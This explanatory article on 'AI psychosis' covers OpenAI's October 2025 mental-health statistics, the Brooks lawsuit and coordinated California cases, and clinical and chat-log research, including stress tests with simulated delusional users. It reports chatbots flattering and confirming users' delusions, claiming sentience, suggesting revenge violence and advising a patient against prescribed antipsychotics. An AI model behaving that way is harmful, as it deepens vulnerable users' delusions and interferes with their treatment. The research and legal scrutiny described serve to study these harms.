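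Later in August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks before killing himself, sued OpenAI. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In September it began sending some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, these models applied its safety guidelines more consistently.

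In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again. Adult users would also be able to have erotic conversations with it. The same month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four of them, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

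### The October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 percent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some people showed both, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

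The 560,000 are users whose conversations OpenAI's system flagged for matching a written guide to warning signs. No clinician examined them. The company cautioned that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In a hypothetical example, if 200,000 of the 800 million users were psychotic or manic that week, and the system caught 80 percent of them but wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users, it would flag 160,000 people correctly and about 400,000 wrongly. The total would be the same 0.07 percent. The true number could also be higher than 560,000 if the system misses people whose delusions look like enthusiasm for mathematics.

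The estimate is even less useful as a measure of harm, because it counts signs of illness in the user regardless of how ChatGPT replied. A woman whose mania began after she stopped taking lithium would count just as Brooks would, even if ChatGPT told her to call her doctor. Among 800 million people, many would be psychotic or manic in any given week even if chatbots had never existed. OpenAI also took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so the estimate doesn't cover the months when Torres, Taylor and Brooks were using ChatGPT.

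OpenAI's other main claim was that the latest update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. It counted a response as undesired if it didn't fully comply with the company's own guidelines. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped with those guidelines by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. The reduction was 65 percent for conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and about 80 percent for emotional reliance. OpenAI compared the update with the August 15 version of GPT-5, not with GPT-4o.

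OpenAI reported a separate comparison with GPT-4o, in which clinicians reviewed replies to difficult mental health conversations and found 39 percent fewer undesired ones from the new model. This is probably the most relevant figure, because the three men used GPT-4o and clinicians made the judgments. It is also much less impressive than the headline result, since the new model still gave 61 undesired replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the figure isn't very precise.

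In an automated test on more than 1,000 conversations, the updated GPT-5 complied with the guidelines 92 percent of the time. The previous GPT-5, part of the model family that OpenAI had released in August as an improvement, complied 27 percent of the time. OpenAI had picked conversations likely to go wrong, so neither score is typical of everyday use.

In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user believes that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT answers that no outside force can do that, suggests slow breathing and recommends talking to a professional or someone he trusts. This is a decent reply to a classic symptom, but Brooks is a harder case because he began with pi and spent his first hours asking things a curious person might ask. The length of his conversation made the problem worse. OpenAI reported over 95 percent reliability in long conversations involving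 self-harm and suicide, but gave no equivalent figure for delusions.

Adler's Times article appeared the next day. He called the release of statistics a small step. Deepfake Watch quotes his objection that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months". Without earlier rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the share of users in trouble was rising or falling. He wanted regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit issue on other safety matters. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes an earlier post by Adler saying that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company".

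The criticism is fair, but the October post was more than advertising. OpenAI volunteered a number that newspapers could turn into half a million people, which a company interested only in looking good probably would not have done. It also promised to include emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies in its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests could eventually supply the comparisons Adler wanted, but OpenAI warned that its methods would keep changing and that later figures might not be directly comparable.

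In November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. These are actual crises that reporters looked into one by one, so they are better evidence of harm than OpenAI's flags. But nobody knows how many cases the reporters missed, so they are no better for estimating how common the harm is.

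### Brooks v. OpenAI

Brooks sued OpenAI and Altman in Los Angeles Superior Court on November 6, 2025 (case 25STCV32386). The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed his suit together with six others. In four of the seven, relatives are suing over a death. Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin are suing over their own injuries.

A summary by Brooks's lawyers at Tech Justice Law, *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, lists claims of defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, Brooks would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, which negligence requires. A California jury can find a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's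 risks outweigh its benefits. Brooks can recover damages if he wins on any of these claims. He also sues under California's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't give private plaintiffs damages but lets a court order a company to return money it took unfairly, such as a subscription fee, or to change its practices.

The alleged design defects include sycophancy, memory that stores personal details, humanlike mannerisms, prompts that keep a conversation going and round-the-clock availability. The sycophancy claim is much stronger than the availability claim, because OpenAI itself had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for sycophancy days before Brooks asked about pi, whereas every website is available around the clock.

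The failure-to-warn claim will depend largely on what OpenAI knew. Its website carried a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but the notice didn't warn that the chatbot might reinforce a user's delusion, as it did for three weeks when Brooks believed he had broken the world's encryption. The emails of March 2025 and the testers' doubts about HH should help Brooks. So may the account of Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI and told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020 she tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes received disturbing, detailed guidance.

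The summary is less convincing about timing. It says Brooks used earlier versions of ChatGPT without incident until OpenAI released GPT-4o and the product's behavior changed. But GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for a year by May 2025, so Brooks had probably already used it for many of his emails and recipes. The updates of spring 2025 are a more plausible turning point than the original release.

Brooks will also have to prove an injury, and his evidence for that is easier to dispute than his unusually good evidence of what ChatGPT told him. His lawyers call the injury "AI-related delusional disorder", which isn't an established diagnosis. OpenAI can point to Brooks's cannabis use and to his therapist, who did not think he was clinically delusional. Brooks has no psychiatric history, and he can also cite Vasan's reading of the transcript.

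### Twelve cases before one judge

In a motion dated November 14, 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a coordinated proceeding, a California procedure that puts related lawsuits from several counties before one judge. The motion is reproduced in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The lawyers wanted to join their seven cases with the Raines' and estimated that preparing all eight for trial would require testimony from at least 20 OpenAI employees and 15 experts. They argued that the cases involved the same version of the same product. The claim about the version is slightly imprecise, because OpenAI had run at least two versions of GPT-4o in April alone.

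OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request for twelve cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 3, 2026). He did not record the objectors' reasons, but delay was an obvious one for the Raines, who had sued more than two months before Brooks. The order stayed all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. Until then, the parties could not file motions over evidence or argue about whether the complaints were legally sound. The order also made OpenAI's own pending motion for a stay unnecessary.

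The state's Judicial Council then ordered the cases centralized in San Francisco under the number JCCP 5431, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. Brooks still has to prove his own claims because the cases aren't a class action, and the judge can send cases to separate trials. By August 4, 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was approving a plaintiffs' leadership team of four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee. He warned the lawyers to avoid "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco in October, and the group expected them to join the proceeding.

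### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict product liability applies to products and generally not to services. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, Brooks would lose his strict liability claims. He could still argue negligence and unfair competition, but he would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

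A federal judge in Florida took a different approach in May 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide. She let product liability claims proceed as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A California court doesn't have to follow her, and her distinction would be awkward to apply to Brooks's case. Sycophancy results from training choices, which seem like design, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot writes.

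OpenAI could raise other defenses based on those words. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) discusses two that AI companies may try: the First Amendment, which protects speech, and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. Section 230 seems unlikely to apply to Brooks's case because OpenAI's own model wrote the replies he is suing over.

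In April 2026 another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a wrongful death suit over the killing in the First County Bank case proceed alongside the state litigation. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the ruling addressed whether the two sets of cases overlapped enough to justify a pause, so it doesn't help answer the product question.

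On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and Nebraska, filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims that hid harms, including the encouragement of "paranoias and delusions." The states may have an easier task than Brooks on this point. A deception case depends mainly on what OpenAI told its customers, so they may not need to prove that ChatGPT made any particular person delusional.

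## Do chatbots cause psychosis? The evidence and the dispute

"AI psychosis", the popular name for cases like Brooks's, suggests that the cause is already known. The term is not a diagnosis, and people use it for three different claims: that chatbots make healthy people psychotic, that they trigger or worsen psychosis in people vulnerable to it, and that people who are already becoming ill use chatbots and work them into their delusions. Each claim could be true of different people.

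### Healthy, vulnerable or already ill

The claim about healthy people rests on cases like Brooks's, where there was no history of mental illness. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote in August 2025 that the problem wasn't confined to people already at risk. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) suggest in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that a chatbot that adds a great deal to a user's false beliefs, rather than just accepting them, could in theory draw someone with no risk factors into ideas they would never have reached alone, much as a cult might. This fits Brooks's transcript fairly well, since ChatGPT supplied the ideas of both code-breaking and surveillance. But having no diagnosis doesn't prove that a person was healthy, because people prone to psychosis may not be diagnosed until their first episode.

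Psychiatrists who study these cases mostly make the more cautious claim that chatbots may trigger psychosis in people already vulnerable to it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University raised this as a hypothesis in 2023, and Hamilton Morrin of King's College London and Amandeep Jutla of Columbia have since taken similar positions. Psychosis often begins when something sets it off in a vulnerable person. The chair of psychiatry at Michigan Medicine lists first use of a strong drug and the loss of a partner or job as examples, in an article from the university's Eisenberg Family Depression Center. A week of sleepless conversation with a chatbot that keeps agreeing could plausibly do the same.

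*Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes how a chatbot might worsen a user's delusions. *Folie à deux* is a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the technological version, the user suggests a false idea and the chatbot confirms it, which it can do without believing anything. The user becomes more certain and makes a stronger claim, which the chatbot also confirms.

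The most skeptical view is that the illness comes first and the chatbot only gives the delusions a subject. Moore and colleagues note that a psychiatric paper described delusions about an "influencing machine" as early as 1919, and later patients believed that radios or satellites were spying on them. Few people would say that radio caused those illnesses. Heavy chatbot use may also be a symptom, because ChatGPT answers at any hour and someone becoming manic may be awake to use it. Gruber's criticism of the Torres story was close to this view, though he accepted that ChatGPT had fed the delusions. Morrin accepts the history, but in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* he argues that chatbots differ from earlier technologies because they interact with the user.

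David Sacks, an investor who was advising the White House on AI, compared the alarm over AI psychosis to the earlier moral panic over social media. Altman was more cautious, writing in August 2025 that most users can tell reality from role-play but a small percentage can't, and that OpenAI didn't want its AI to reinforce the delusions of people in a fragile state. This is roughly Østergaard's view, and it is also convenient for a company because it attributes the origin of the problem to the user.

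### Is it psychosis?

Many psychiatrists object to the word "psychosis". Nicholls and colleagues, who include Morrin and Thomas Pollak, also of King's, write that it overstates the clinical picture. Most reported cases involve delusions, often grandiose ones, without the hallucinations, disordered thought or loss of motivation typical of illnesses such as schizophrenia. They prefer "AI-associated delusions". Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. His term doesn't imply that AI caused the psychosis.

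The objection seems right for people like Brooks, but it may partly reflect where the cases come from. Newspapers and support groups are more likely to hear from people who are well enough to tell their story. By contrast, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) found 28 patients with AI psychosis in the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center, including seven with schizophrenia and seven with bipolar disorder with psychotic features. None had delusional disorder, the diagnosis for people who have delusions and few other symptoms, though Brooks's lawyers use a version of that name for his injury. The Vanderbilt sample is skewed the other way because it excluded anyone without a diagnosed psychotic disorder.

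### Case reports

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is probably the first case published in a peer-reviewed clinical journal. The patient, a medical professional with no history of psychosis, came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through ChatGPT. According to Live Science, the chatbot mentioned "emerging digital resurrection tools" and told her she was "at the edge of something". Her delusions resolved after she went into hospital and took antipsychotic medication. They came back three months later, after she had stopped the medication, restarted prescription stimulants and continued to use chatbots heavily. Stopping the medication or restarting the stimulants could have caused the relapse, so it doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed. Jutla, who wasn't involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole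 cause.

Drugs are an even more plausible cause in a British case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who took about 10 grams of dried mushrooms at one event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He slept about five hours over six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o. One of its replies read, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of his mania.

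The report is better evidence of a narrower harm, that a chatbot can interfere with treatment even when something else started the illness. GPT-4o advised the patient not to take olanzapine, an antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him under mental health law, and on the ward he agreed to take the drug.

Some published cases may not belong under the label. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever, a fast heartbeat and fluctuating confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain.

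### How many users would fall ill anyway?

A simple estimate shows why adding more cases can't establish a cause. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, a round number close to what epidemiologists have found across many countries. Nicholls and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of more than 900 million ChatGPT users. If chatbots had no effect whatever, the expected number of users falling ill in a year would be

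900,000,000 × 25 ÷ 100,000 = 225,000.

About 13,000 of them would fall ill in any three weeks, the length of Brooks's conversation. Some would spend their first sleepless nights typing to ChatGPT. If one in a hundred did, that would produce 2,250 alarming transcripts a year, compared with the nearly 50 people in crisis the Times found.

A collection of cases contains only people who used a chatbot and fell ill. To find out whether the chatbot raised the risk, researchers would also have to count the users who stayed well and compare both groups with similar people who didn't use chatbots. Without that comparison, neither 50 cases nor 5,000 would show that chatbots increase the number of people who become psychotic.

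By the same arithmetic, if chatbots increased the rate by 1 percent, 2,250 more people would become psychotic every year, a change that would be very hard to see in national statistics. Skeptics can fairly point out that none of these studies has shown a rise in the total number of people becoming psychotic, but that is a good argument only against a large effect on healthy people, not a small one. It also has little bearing on whether chatbots make existing illness worse, since the estimate counts only new cases.

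### Psychiatric records

Searches of medical records start with a known number of patients. Østergaard's group searched the notes of 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The notes of 126 patients contained "ChatGPT", "chatbot" or one of 20 variant spellings. Two researchers judged the notes on 38 of these patients compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the main problem in 11, and other cases involved self-harm and eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company.

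The Danish researchers wrote that these notes were not evidence of causation, because nobody knows how the patients would have done without a chatbot. Østergaard made a stronger claim in Aarhus University's *New research*, saying that chatbot use appears to contribute significantly to consolidating delusions. He may well be right, but his data don't establish it.

Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and April 2026. They identified 28 patients with AI psychosis and sorted them into categories that roughly match the three claims. They judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, had become the object of a delusion in six and had brought on new symptoms in three who were previously healthy. One patient fit no category. Another 28 patients had delusions involving AI but no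 recorded chatbot use, which supports the skeptics' point that AI, like radio, can become part of a delusion even if the patient hasn't interacted with it.

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is reasonable, but clinicians may also ask more questions when a patient is psychotic for the first time. A first episode also doesn't imply good health beforehand, since 25 of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication and 24 had a history of outpatient treatment.

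The study can't prove that chatbots worsen psychosis, because the raters put patients in the AI psychosis group only if the notes suggested that a chatbot had done so. Its total is probably also too low, since nobody required clinicians to ask about chatbots. One Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven such patients in one year, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, Becker's Behavioral Health's summary of the Times's January 2026 survey of clinicians. Bergson and colleagues note that their rate, 0.013 percent, is close to OpenAI's estimates. But they counted patients over more than three years, and OpenAI counted users and messages in a typical week, so the similarity means little.

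### Users' chat logs

Chat logs record what the chatbot wrote, which clinicians' notes usually leave out. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. They used a language model to label 391,562 messages and checked a sample by hand. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 percent of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest.

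The researchers also confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about others. Like Taylor, one user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he resurrect her first and take revenge with her beside him. The paper is inconsistent about how often chatbots encouraged violence, giving 17 percent of cases in one passage and a third in others. The logs come only from people whose conversations went badly, so neither figure applies to ordinary users.

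Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same kind of logs, again from 19 people, to test whether the influence runs both ways. Their model estimates the chance that a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

log-odds = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

Here α is a baseline, z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and z₂ is the accumulated influence of the user's. Each delusional message raises its sender's z, which then decays from turn to turn. The β values weight each influence. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

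Mehta and colleagues then removed the chatbot's term from the user's equation, as if chatbots only echoed their users. This made the model fit the logs much worse (the test statistic was 2,988, and about 8 would have been conventionally significant). Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next message, but it faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted somewhat longer. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones. That would help explain why Brooks was still getting the same answer when he asked for reassurance for the fiftieth time.

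This is the best evidence so far for mutual reinforcement, and it counts against the view that chatbots only reflect what users bring. But it doesn't show cause. If a user was becoming more manic for some other reason, both sides of the conversation could grow more delusional together, and the chatbot's messages would help predict the user's without affecting them. The labels are also rough, since human raters disagreed about a third of the time when the labeling model marked a user's message as delusional. Mehta and colleagues say the proper test, an experiment that varied the chatbot's behavior toward real people, would be unethical.

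### Tests with invented users

Researchers can experiment freely on the chatbots, however. Elaine Shen, Ragy Girgis, Jutla and colleagues wrote 79 messages showing signs of psychosis and 79 comparable ordinary ones, and sent each to three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. Clinicians rated the 474 replies without knowing which version had produced them. *JAMA Psychiatry* published the study, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, in March 2026.

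For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate reply were 26 times as high for the psychotic messages. A second analysis, which took each version separately, gave 43, the number in Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). Both figures are odds ratios, which are larger than the ratio of the probabilities, so the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, overstates the difference. If 10 percent of the ordinary messages had drawn a poor reply, for example, an odds ratio of 26 would mean that about 74 percent of the psychotic ones did, roughly seven times the rate.

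In the separate analysis, the ratio was 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for the paid version of GPT-5, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that GPT-5 was better. Grandiose messages drew worse replies than plainly delusional ones, which is discouraging for people whose trouble begins with grandiose ideas, as Brooks's did. However, each test used a single message with no prior conversation.

Nicholls, a doctoral student at the City University of New York, and his colleagues tested how a long conversation affects a chatbot's replies. One of them played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe, as Torres did, that reality is a simulation. Their conversation with an early version of GPT-5 ran to 116 turns, and the model went along with the delusion, took the name Anima and claimed it was becoming conscious. They then sent a new message from Lee to five models, either on its own,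 after the first 50 turns of that conversation or after all of it. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behavior, such as accepting the delusion or advising Lee to act on it.

| Model | Average risk score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 |

GPT-4o's score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation. GPT-5.2's score was lower with the conversation than without it, and its replies cited Lee's earlier messages as reasons for concern. When Lee asked for help with a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 refused and instead drafted a letter saying that he was not okay and needed support.

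Nicholls and colleagues scored flattery separately from acceptance of the delusion, and found little flattery even in some of the most dangerous replies. A chatbot can do damage just by accepting a false belief and building on it. They tested the original release of GPT-4o, so the spring 2025 updates can't fully explain the model's behavior.

These experiments show that some models will reinforce a delusion and that companies can build models that mostly don't. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Nicholls said it was reasonable to hold AI companies to the better standard now that two had met it. But Lee was fictional, so his conversation can't show how such replies affect a real person.

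Using *DelusionEval*, the test built from real users' logs, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) found that more context made harmful behavior more common and that newer and larger models weren't reliably better. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30 to 41 percent. Nicholls's result may differ partly because the conversations were different. By the fiftieth turn, Lee was describing strange perceptions and attributing them to a simulation, which a model can recognize as symptoms more easily than an enthusiasm for new mathematics.
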